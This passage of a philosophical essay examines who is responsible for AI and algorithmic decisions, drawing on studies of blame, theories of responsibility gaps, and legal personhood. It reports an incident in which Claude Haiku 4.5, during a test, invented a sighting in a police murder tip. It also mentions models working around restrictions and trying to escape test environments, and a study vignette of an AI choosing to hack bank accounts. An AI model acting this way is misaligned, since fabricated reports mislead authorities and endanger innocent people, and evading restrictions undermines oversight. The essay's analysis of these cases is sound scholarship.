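Courts and the public hold companies responsible, through fines and blame, even though a company itself feels nothing. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that we can properly hold a group responsible if it faces a moral choice, can form a judgement about it, and can act on that judgement. They also argued that a group's judgement can differ from those of its members. Suppose a three-member parole board releases a prisoner only if he has reformed and has somewhere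 to live. One member believes both, another believes only that he has reformed, and the third believes only that he has somewhere to live. If the board votes on each question separately, it answers yes to both by two votes to one and releases him, although two of its members would have kept him in prison.

As Semler points out, however, a company is made up of people who have feelings. They can be ashamed of what the company did, explain it to the victims and change its policy. The comparison therefore shows that an agent can be responsible without feelings of its own, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can be, since an algorithm has no members to have those feelings.

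### Machines that give moral reasons

Véliz's 2021 claim that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, no longer describes the most capable systems well. If a user tells a 2026 language model that a loan applicant missed her payments because she was in hospital, the model may change its recommendation and explain why. It can also refuse a request on moral grounds. Semler borrows a test of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, restating it in one's own words, and applying it to a similar case. Language models can often do all three in conversation.

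None of this affects Véliz's main argument. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing would probably talk fluently about pain whether or not it felt any, so its fluency is poor evidence that it feels pain.

For a functionalist, it matters most whether the reasons a system gives are the ones that determine its decisions. An applicant's hospital stay, for example, should affect the decision, but the order of the facts on the form should not. A system could explain this perfectly when asked and still fail to act on it when sorting ten thousand applications. Semler accepts that some existing systems use moral concepts accurately, but she does not treat this as proof that they possess the concepts, and she says that simple chatbots are not moral agents. It is therefore still safe to claim that the formulas courts use cannot grasp moral reasons, but the same claim about the best language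 models now needs an argument.

### Fair results without an agent

The intuitive premise that only moral agents should make moral decisions has awkward consequences. A city might pay a heating grant to every household on its low-income register whenever the average temperature stays below freezing for a week. A thermostat connected to a payment system could run the scheme. It would determine who receives public money, which is a moral matter, without understanding cold or poverty. Yet this seems to wrong nobody, and a caseworker who used her own judgement might do worse if she favoured people she liked.

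The same can be true when lives are at stake. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) describes software that arranges kidney exchanges among patients whose willing donors are a poor match. It searches for chains of swaps and weighs factors such as each patient's age, time on the list and distance from the hospital. Some patients get a kidney as a result and others keep waiting. If the software's priorities are fair, it would be odd to object that it is not a moral agent.

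A defender of the premise can say that the moral decision came earlier, when the council or the doctors set the priorities, and that the machine only carries it out. This reply is plausible, but it gives up most of the conclusion. If moral agency at the design stage is enough, a parole formula can meet the requirement too, as long as the people who adopted it chose its factors and weights for reasons they can defend.

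A narrower objection remains. Sometimes nobody made the moral choice, as when a system learned its weights from old records and no one asked whether the facts it weighs ought to count. A system may also apply a rule to a case that whoever wrote it never considered. And some decisions, such as criminal sentences, are meant to express condemnation, which a thermostat cannot do. Semler adds that a robot judge's lack of consciousness would not be a sufficient objection. If a machine could be a moral agent without being conscious, opponents of robot judges would have to explain what consciousness contributes to sentencing in particular.

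### The mind people see in a machine

People can object to a machine judge without having a theory of moral agency, but they do have impressions of machines' minds. Psychologists who study these impressions distinguish two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency here means the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and experience means the capacity to feel things such as fear or pain. People usually see an adult human as high in both, and a machine as having some agency but almost no experience.

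In nine studies published in 2018, Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, tested whether such impressions explain resistance. Their participants were online volunteers in the United States and Canada. In most of the studies, they rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for either a human or a machine to make a life-changing decision:

| Decision | Human | Machine |
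|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| The same strike, with success and failure averaged | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The parole gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, more than three times the average that Zehnle and colleagues found for law and public safety. The descriptions of the two decision-makers may have contributed to its size. The human one was a panel of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, whereas the machine was a government supercomputer used for all kinds of calculations. Participants also read that parole decisions take account of a prisoner's remorse and emotional testimony from victims. They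 could reasonably have concluded that the panel was better qualified.

Good outcomes did not remove the objection. When the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders, people became more willing to accept both the officer and the computer, but the gap between them did not detectably change. In the final surgery study, the child regained control of his body, and participants still preferred the doctor. The objection therefore can't be explained only by an expectation that the machine would choose wrongly in that case, though people may still have doubted that it would do well the next time.

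Bigman and Gray then looked at perceived mind. In the parole study, the supercomputer scored 2.7 out of 5 for agency and 1.2 for experience, while the panel scored 3.9 and 3.7. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a gap remains after a statistical adjustment for another difference, here the one in perceived mind. Adjusting for perceived mind reduced the parole gap from about 1.6 points to about 0.6. In both surgery studies, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Agency and experience each accounted for part of the gap in most of the studies, but only agency clearly did so when the surgery succeeded.

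This result fits the argument from missing agency, but a mediation analysis cannot show that seeing little mind in the machine caused people to object. Some may have disliked the idea of a machine judge and rated its mind low for that reason. The questions about agency in the parole study also covered intelligence, foresight and the ability to think things through, so a low score may mean only that someone thought the machine less competent. And these analyses did not measure whether people thought the machine could be blamed. They support the idea that people want a decision-maker with a mind, but they do not support any particular explanation of why.

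Another study tried to change perceived experience directly. Some participants heard the medical computer say in a flat voice that it had no emotions, and others heard it describe its emotions in an expressive voice. The expressive version raised the computer's experience score only from 1.1 to just under 2, and made no detectable difference to whether people would let it decide. Bigman and Gray suggest that people may have found an emotional machine eerie, which would have cancelled any benefit. Because participants thought even the expressive computer felt very little, the study doesn't show how people would respond to a machine they believed had feelings.

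Limiting the machine to advice worked better. Of 100 people asked who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone. Most people who object to a machine making moral decisions will apparently also give up the objection if the machine saves enough extra lives, but only when they can compare it directly with the alternative. When the doctor and the computer each had a 75 per cent success rate, 7 per cent of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95 per cent, 72 per cent chose it, and the other 28 per cent still preferred the doctor, whose decisions would turn out badly five times as often. But when participants rated only one decision-maker, success rates had no detectable effect, and the 95 per cent computer scored slightly lower than the 75 per cent doctor.

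### Judging what a machine has done

If people see little mind in machines, we might expect them to judge a machine's actions mainly by the damage, as they would judge a faulty appliance. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, found a tendency in this direction. They analysed the answers of 625 people in Britain, who read nine short stories about a character called Alice. In one she swerves to avoid a falling tree and injures a pedestrian, and in another she consistently gives women smaller pay rises. Some participants read that Alice was a human, and the rest read that she was a machine, whose described abilities to think and to feel varied. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was.

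The researchers then estimated how wrongness (*W*) depends on perceived harm (*H*) and perceived intention (*I*), all on a scale from 0 to 1:

- For a human, *W* = 0.161 + 0.204*H* + 0.372*I* + 0.226*HI*
- For a machine, *W* = 0.199 + 0.334*H* + 0.216*I* + 0.158*HI*

For a serious accident, with harm at 0.8 and intention at 0.1, the formulas give a wrongness of 0.38 if Alice is human and 0.50 if she is a machine. For a deliberate but minor harm, with harm at 0.2 and intention at 0.9, they give 0.58 for the human and 0.49 for the machine. People therefore make less allowance for a machine's accidents but hold its apparent intentions against it less. This may be why, as Bonnefon and colleagues report, people feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does. They may suspect that the human discriminated on purpose.

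Describing the machine as more able to think and plan brought judgements of it closer to judgements of a human. For the serious accident, the estimates are 0.42 for a machine with high agency and 0.52 for one with low agency. Describing it as more able to feel had no consistent effect, although some estimates were statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. On this evidence, ordinary people are closer to Semler than to Véliz, because their judgements of a machine depend more on what they think it can do than on what they think it can feel.

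*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found a larger role for the AI's perceived capacity to feel. In the first study, 180 people read about AI systems that had, for example, shown violent videos to children or labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. On average, they assigned 8 per cent of the responsibility to the AI, 40 per cent to the programmer, 35 per cent to the company and 17 per cent to the government. People who saw more mind in the AI gave it a larger share, and perceived experience predicted this more strongly than perceived agency did.

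Joo then gave the AI a personality. In her second study, some participants read that the system behind an unfair vaccine list or the censorship of news was a tall 30-year-old man called Tay, who liked hiking and owned a dog. They rated its fault at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for a system without a personality. They did not blame the company or the programmer any less. In the third study, where the shares again had to add up to 100, a guitar-playing AI called Tony received 10 per cent of the responsibility instead of 6, and the company's share fell from 29 per cent to 23. Both changes were only just statistically significant, even on one-sided tests.

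Véliz's fear that blaming algorithms lets people escape responsibility has limited support. Joo's participants shifted blame away from the company only when they had to divide a fixed total, and even then they blamed the company more than the AI. However, Joo collected her data in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and the AI systems in her stories had done nothing as deliberate as committing a crime.

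Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told a story in which the AI does commit one. Someone empties other people's bank accounts by hacking, and the versions differ in who had the idea and who did the hacking. British and American participants rated how much each party was to blame from 0 to 100, and the ratings did not have to add up to anything:

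| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 47 | 87 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 57 | 87 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

People readily blamed an AI, and they blamed it more than its user when it had chosen the crime. Whether it had also chosen its own goal made almost no difference. But they blamed an AI less than a human who did the same thing. An AI that followed an order to hack scored 47 for blame, while a human who followed the same order scored 87. People seem to accept obeying orders as an excuse much more readily from an AI, presumably because they assume a human could have refused.

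In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft. Compared with the earlier versions, adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. Splitting the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out also reduced blame for the user. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. Who escapes blame may therefore depend on how many other parties the story mentions, not just on how human the AI seems.

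### The expectation that machines will add up the consequences

People could also see a machine as unfit to make moral decisions because they expect it to reason like a utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, so they may accept killing one person to save five. People often distrust someone who reasons this way, perhaps because they wonder whether they might be the one killed.

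People seem to expect machines to make utilitarian choices. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, people usually blame a human more for sacrificing one person to save several than for refusing to, but for a machine this difference disappears or even reverses. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied trust in advice about such dilemmas in four experiments with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones and expected the AI advisers to give utilitarian answers. Even when participants agreed with an AI's advice, they thought they were more likely to disagree with the AI in future than with a human adviser.

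Participants also distrusted human advisers who gave utilitarian advice, but people suspect a machine of this kind of reasoning before it has given any advice. This could matter for algorithms that judge people, because a system that recommends detention to reduce total crime does weigh one person's liberty against benefits to others. A defendant who objects to that would have the same complaint against a human judge who reasoned that way.

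### Legal personhood

The law can treat something as a person without settling whether it is a moral agent. A legal person is anything that can hold its own rights and duties. It can own property, make contracts and be a defendant in court. Companies are legal persons, and some scholars think that certain AI systems should be too.

On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Véliz, who has a similar concern, argues that punishing a robot would be mere theatre, since a robot doesn't value freedom and would lose nothing by being locked in a cell.

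Christian List defends limited personhood for some AI systems in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He extends his account of companies to machines, and tentatively argues that an AI system that met the same conditions could be a responsible agent with some rights and a legal personality. In high-stakes settings, he would allow autonomous systems only if their makers had designed them to function as moral agents or if some arrangement transferred liability to another party. His proposal partly responds to the claim that sometimes no human is to blame for what such a system does.

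Making an AI system a legal person would help someone it injured only if the system, like a company, had assets to pay damages. If it had none, its developer could use it to avoid liability. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the developer to fund or insure the system, but they could require that without making the system a person. Even if paid, the victim would have no one to explain the decision unless the system could give its actual reasons.

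The experiments suggest one way the Pope's warning could prove right. Juries in many American states divide fault among the parties in percentages that add up to 100. When Joo's participants divided blame this way, they assigned less to the company if the AI was humanlike. If an AI system became a defendant, any share of fault the jury assigned to it would have to come out of the other parties' shares.

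## The responsibility gap: the argument that no one can be blamed

Proposals to make AI systems legal persons rest partly on the claim that when a learning system does harm, sometimes no human is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a case where blame seems warranted but no one meets the conditions for it. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* brought the phrase into the debate about machines in 2004, and people who object to algorithmic decisions have relied on versions of his argument since.

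### From lifts to weapons

Matthias starts from the ordinary way of assigning responsibility for machines. The maker specifies what a machine will do, and whoever uses it as specified takes over responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. Machines that learn do not fit this arrangement, because their behaviour depends on what happens to them after they leave the factory.

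One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The maker could not have predicted this, since the system had changed its own settings. Nor could the maker have removed all such errors beforehand. The system improves by trial and error while it works, so some errors are unavoidable. As a set of premises, the argument is:

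1. The people who make or use a learning system cannot fully foresee or control what it does.
2. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, what she was bringing about.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, some of the harms that learning systems cause are no one's fault.

The argument does not apply to every algorithm. A points table like the Public Safety Assessment follows the rules its designers wrote, and anyone can work out its result in advance by hand. The designers can't tell whether a flagged defendant would really have committed a crime, but a judge can't either. Learning systems are different, even those that stop learning once they are in use, as most language models do. Nobody wrote out the rules these systems follow, and users put them in situations that nobody tested.

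Matthias was writing about responsibility in general, while Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a practical conclusion for war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this without malfunctioning, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when the aircraft does it.

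The programmers may have warned the army that the system could choose wrong targets. The more it makes its own choices, the less those choices are theirs, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown-up children do. The commander might seem to be in the position of an artillery officer, who accepts that some shells will land off target. But a shell doesn't pick its target, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold her responsible for choices that the weapon made. That leaves the weapon, which nobody can punish unless it can suffer. He then adds two more steps:

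5. It is wrong to use a weapon if there is typically no one who is responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use autonomous weapons.

Sparrow bases the fifth premise on respect. He argues that we treat enemy soldiers like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He says "typically" because accidents happen in every war. He did not apply the conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to artillery.

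If we owe this much to an enemy soldier, we would seem to owe it to a citizen whom the state locks up. Sparrow's premise extends more naturally to courts than to lifts or hospitals. Matthias describes an accident in which a remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. No one is responsible, and society shares the cost. People accept that about accidents, but they have more reason to object when a decision takes away someone's life or liberty.

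### Blame for taking the risk

The first premise is that nobody can *fully* foresee or control a learning system, but the second is only that blame requires *enough* knowledge and control. The argument therefore works only if less than full control is too little, which is often false. We blame a drunk driver who hits someone, even though he didn't know that he would, because he knew that drunk drivers hit people. Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He says that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. By that standard we couldn't blame the drunk driver, since he too knew only the general risk.

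*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, bases its argument on a similar example. A woman with epilepsy decides to drive, has a seizure, and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control of the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk and took it. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon is in the same position. He can't predict which civilians it might kill by mistake, but he knows, or ought to know, that it might kill some.

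The chapter also compares him with an officer who gives a gun to a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. Sparrow uses child soldiers to argue the opposite, that no one is responsible for such killings, because the children are independent enough to be outside their commander's control but too immature to be responsible themselves. The chapter's verdict is easier to accept, since an officer who arms a child clearly does wrong. But he does wrong even if the child never fires the gun. Someone who sides with Sparrow can therefore say that we blame the officer for arming the child, not for the killing.

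A better reply from the gap's defenders is that some risks are worth taking. A healthy, sober and careful driver knows that cars kill people, but if a child runs out in front of her and dies, we don't blame her, because it was reasonable for her to drive. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers designed it to err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. Suppose it tells a healthy man that he has cancer, which costs him money and causes him great distress. Everybody foresaw that this would happen to someone, and nobody did anything wrong. The handbook chapter concedes that there may be a gap when a harm is unforeseeable. This case suggests that blame can also be missing when people foresaw the harm and rightly accepted the risk.

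Not every harm that no one can be blamed for is a responsibility gap. A storm can destroy a house without leaving a gap, because nobody reasonably expects to find a culprit. In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much can be assigned to anyone under the leading theories. He also discusses a three-part test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich: something with at least minimal agency did the act, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

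The third part of the test matters a great deal for algorithmic decisions. The careful parole officer was not to blame when a man whose release she had recommended attacked a stranger. If an algorithm makes the same reasonable forecast and is wrong, there is no gap, because a person would not have been to blame either. Most errors of a well-made forecasting system are of this kind.

A responsibility gap requires the system to do something that would be wrong if a person did it. It might, for example, have learned to mark prisoners down for spelling mistakes in their letters. Even then, the designers would often be at fault for not checking. Da Silva reports that the philosopher Peter Königs calls responsibility gaps a mirage because he thinks the harms come from reckless or malicious developers or users. That is too strong, since careful people can miss things. But there are far fewer cases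 than Matthias's argument suggests in which a system does wrong and reasonable testing would not have revealed the problem. Such cases should also become rarer, because each publicised failure makes similar ones easier to foresee.

### Many hands

On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. The crew had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, because so many people contributed that it is hard to say how responsible each one is. Computers tend to make the problem worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

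Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed responsibility gap in AI reduces to one of two older problems, depending on how we understand an AI system's agency. Either we look for responsible individuals and face the problem of many hands, or we give up on individuals and accept that a collective can be responsible. In a related reply to Sparrow, Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

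The handbook chapter also rejects the responsibility gap, but distinguishes it from the problem of many hands. In the ferry case, several people were responsible, and the difficulty was finding out who they were and how responsible each was. In a true gap, there is no responsible person to find, however thorough the inquiry. Matthias could therefore answer that a complete record of who did what would solve the problem of many hands but not the responsibility gap.

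That answer is right about the concepts, but it makes the gap look less specific to machines. The three-member parole board described earlier votes on each condition separately and so releases a man whom two of its members would have kept in prison. If there were a third condition, and each member answered no to a different one, the board would release a man whom all three would have kept in prison. If he then attacked someone, each member could point out that their own answers would have kept him in prison. Da Silva discusses cases with this structure, which involve only three people and no machine, as possible responsibility gaps. The usual remedy is to hold the board responsible as a body and change its voting procedure. If AI gaps resemble this one, similar remedies may work for them.

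### Too much responsibility

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects the conclusion in a different way. He thinks when AI does harm, a great many people are responsible. He starts with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an acknowledgement, an account of what happened, and an assurance that he had taken care.

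Kiener derives a general rule from this. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. Engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users all have such obligations, so when an AI system injures someone, many of them will owe the victim an answer. Adding more people does not reduce what each one owes. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, each is fully responsible for the death.

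This abundance creates a dilemma. In practice, nobody can call hundreds of people to account, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position can take responsibility by declaring that she does. Others then have her permission to direct their questions to her, so they are not singling her out unfairly.

Defenders of the gap can object that Kiener has changed the subject, since Matthias claimed that there might be no one to blame, and Kiener agrees that someone who was careful can avoid blame. Kiener responds that once there is a fair practice of giving answers, blame is needed only if the answers reveal a fault.

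Kiener's argument is persuasive for a victim who mainly wants acknowledgement, but less so for someone who wants the reasons for a decision. Kiener says that an answer can be as brief as "I did my best", and that the person giving it need not be able to explain in detail what happened. A prisoner refused parole by an AI system could hear fifty people sincerely say that they acted in good faith and still not learn why he is in prison. Responsibility can therefore be abundant, as Kiener defines it, even when no one gives the prisoner the reasons he most wants.

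### Different gaps and the wish to punish

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of things that can be missing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, which could all appear in the same parole system:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The system does wrong in a way that careful testing would not have revealed |
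| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain the conduct involved | Staff cannot make sense of the part they played in a refusal |
| Public accountability | Reasons that the public can obtain | The agency cannot tell a prisoner or a journalist why the system refuses so many people |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise what they ought to do about the system | The engineers leave safety to the agency, and the agency leaves it to the engineers |

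Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. Distinguishing the gaps matters because a remedy for one can leave another open. Da Silva's example is rules that require AI systems to be explainable, which may improve public accountability but still leave no one to blame. Compensation also leaves the culpability gap open, because an insurer can pay the victim even when nobody was at fault.

In 2016, the philosopher John Danaher described a further problem he called the retribution gap. People who suffer harm often want to see someone punished, but if a robot did the harm, there may be no appropriate person to punish. Unlike the culpability gap, this gap exists only if people are angry about the harm. If they are angry enough, they may settle for a scapegoat, such as a junior employee who happened to be on duty.

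People are sometimes willing to blame a machine. Carro and Lagnado's participants gave an AI that chose to hack bank accounts 74 out of 100 for blame. Punishing one is harder. Sparrow accepts that destroying a robot might satisfy the desire for revenge, but he denies that it would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that the lack of anyone to punish may partly explain why many people find military robots terrifying and morally odious. The same lack could also help explain resistance to algorithmic judges, but none of the experiments described so far tested this by varying whether there would be someone to punish.

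How seriously we should take an unsatisfied wish to punish depends on the role of feelings in responsibility. Followers of Strawson tie responsibility to resentment and indignation, so for them it is a serious problem when these feelings have no fitting target. Someone who thinks of blame as a judgement of fault can regard the wish as an understandable mistake, like anger at a storm. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that this old question about feelings is a key one in the new debate, and conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology.

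### Whether a gap would be bad

Even if the responsibility gap is real, it might do little harm. The handbook chapter argues that two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing further harm and affirming the victim's worth, can be achieved in other ways. If a hiring program ignores women's applications, an engineer may be able to correct it without anyone being punished. If an autonomous weapon kills a soldier, his funeral can honour him whether or not anyone is to blame.

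Neither example is conclusive for decisions about liberty. Engineers correct errors when someone has a reason to make them, and the prospect of blame is one such reason. A funeral affirms the worth of the dead, but a man imprisoned for a year because of a faulty system is alive and can reasonably want an admission that the decision was wrong.

Danaher went further in 2022 and argued that some gaps are desirable. His argument, as Da Silva summarises it, concerns tragic choices, in which even the right decision harms someone who has grounds for complaint. People can accept the burden of such a choice, deny that it is tragic, or delegate it. Danaher thinks each response is sometimes appropriate. Delegating to a machine spares people anguish that the machine does not feel, and it may make them more willing to do what ought to be done.

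Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring gave a different reason in 2023. They argued that it can be bad for a person to be responsible for wrongdoing, even if she feels no distress about it. If so, there is some reason to automate decisions that carry a high risk of wrongdoing, because fewer people will be responsible for wrongdoing. They did not claim that this reason outweighs all others.

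Bail decisions fit Danaher's description well. Any workable policy will jail some people who would have stayed out of trouble, release some who go on to commit crimes, or do both. A judge who makes these choices every day might be glad to share the burden. But the relief goes to the judge, who chose the job, while the defendant, who did not choose to be judged, loses someone to hold responsible. The argument is stronger for software that allocates kidneys, because doctors choosing among dying patients carry a heavy burden and the patients may care more about fair rules than about having someone to blame. In either setting, someone who delegates a decision purely to escape blame may deserve blame for doing so, and then there would be no responsibility gap.

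### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that this happened during an automated test. The model's task was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", and one page had a police tip form. Claude claimed to have seen someone near the street named on the page, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description", but the page didn't describe the killer.

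According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Claude was not judging anyone, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar incidents as minimal. But a more convincing tip could have directed detectives towards an innocent person. The case also looks like a responsibility gap at first, because a human who invented a sighting in a murder case would deserve blame, but no human decided to send this tip. Whether anyone at Anthropic deserves blame depends on which act we ask about.

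Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone there foresaw this particular message or had a chance to stop it. If we consider only the sending of the tip, the staff meet neither the control nor the knowledge condition.

Running the test was a separate act, and Anthropic meets the control condition for it because the company chose to let a model carry out tasks the model had invented, on strangers' live websites. The best evidence of what the company knew is the instructions. Bot Mutiny reports that they barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details, or submitting anything "destructive". Whoever wrote that list had foreseen that the model might do harm on other people's websites. Yet the list did not rule out submitting forms, one of the most common things to do on a web page. Even a person who did not predict a murder tip could have seen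 that a model inventing its own tasks might send false information to someone who would take it seriously.

Anthropic could reply that the instructions did forbid lying to the police about a murder, because such a lie is "destructive". A person would probably have understood them that way, but the company could not safely assume that the model would. Véliz's example of a machine told not to make anyone cry illustrates the risk of relying on short lists of prohibitions.

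The long silence afterwards was a third act, this time an omission. Checking what the model had sent did not require predicting it. Bot Mutiny reports that the company later turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, which shows that it had at least one further means of control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another, for a different kind of incident, in which software blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Such software controls a type of action without anyone having to predict each instance, which is a practical answer to Matthias's first premise.

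The remaining candidate for blame is Claude. It could apparently have chosen a different task, which is a kind of control. A language model can usually explain why it is wrong to give the police false information, but a functionalist like Semler would ask whether that reason influenced what the model did, and here it seems not to have. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the incidents it disclosed to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The tip doesn't obviously fit that description, since Claude faced no restriction on forms. It looks more like Claude did what it was asked without regard for whether its words were true.

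There is little sign of a gap if we treat Anthropic as a single agent. The company controlled the test and the monitoring, and it should have known the risk. It is less clear which individual, if any, is to blame, because we don't know from the published accounts who designed the task, who wrote the instructions or who should have read the records, and each of them may have made only a small mistake. This is the problem of many hands, as Llorca Albareda's argument would lead us to expect. The case also gives some support to Kiener, because Anthropic owed the police an answer whether or not any employee was seriously at fault, and the police objected to how long the answer took.

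### Naming someone in advance

A company that tests its own model on its own initiative is an easy case. Harder ones will arise when one organisation builds a system, another adapts it and a third uses it. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard for settling legal responsibility before anything goes wrong. They take their model from medieval English law on animals, and classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them:

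| | Someone is accountable | No one clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | "Pomeranians", such as a city's advice chatbot | "Foxes", such as a freely copied model that gives bad coding advice |
| Higher risk | "Pit bulls", such as a system that ranks emergency patients | "Wolves", such as a network of AI agents that earns money and creates more agents |

A parole or bail system would be a pit bull, because it can do great harm but has an owner, the public authority that has to adopt it. Before the first case, the authority can therefore name an official who will explain the system, investigate complaints and have the power to suspend it. The legislature can make the state liable for wrongful detention. This approach is hard to apply to wolves, because by definition there is no one to name.

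Sparrow would object that this is unfair to the official, who would be responsible for decisions she didn't make. This objection is strong if she faces punishment for them, but much weaker if she accepted the role freely, has real power over the system, and faces questions and perhaps dismissal instead of prison. Kiener's worry about singling people out arbitrarily is also unconvincing once someone has agreed to answer for the decisions.

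Assigning someone responsibility in advance cannot make that person blameworthy. Da Silva points out that the moral gap remains if the person who is legally liable is not morally responsible. The philosopher David Enoch thinks people can take responsibility for harms that were not their fault, but he denies that they can choose to be blameworthy. So no one may be to blame for some wrongs, however well the authority plans.

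Whether the lack of anyone to blame counts against the algorithm depends on what would replace it. A careful judge who makes an honest mistake is not to blame either, and nobody thinks this is a reason to do without judges. The algorithm is worse in this respect only when it causes a wrong for which a judge would have deserved blame but no one behind the algorithm does. If it also wrongly jails fewer people than judges do, rejecting it to avoid these cases means accepting more wrongful detentions so that someone can be blamed for some of them. Sparrow's appeal to respect does not clearly favour that trade, because the people wrongly detained deserve respect too. For a system with an owner, a possible responsibility gap is therefore mainly a reason to decide beforehand who will answer for the system. It becomes a reason not to use the system if no one with the power to stop it will accept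 that role.

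## The human who approves the algorithm's output

An official who agrees in advance to answer for a whole system may never see an individual case. Most institutions rely instead on human oversight, in which a person reviews an algorithm's output and can change it. A judge looks at a risk score before setting bail, for example, or a loan officer reads a recommendation before signing the letter. Whoever signs off takes responsibility, at least in theory. Oversight is appealing as an easy answer to the objection about responsibility because it lets the institution keep using the algorithm and still gives the public someone to blame. However, the public may not blame the reviewer in practice, and if it does, she may not deserve it.

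### Whether following an algorithm protects a judge

Some legal scholars worry that a risk score lets judges deflect blame. If a judge releases a defendant with a high score and he commits a crime, everyone can see that she ignored a warning. If she follows the algorithm and it turns out to be wrong, she can point to the score. A judge who wants to avoid blame would then follow the algorithm whatever she thought of it.

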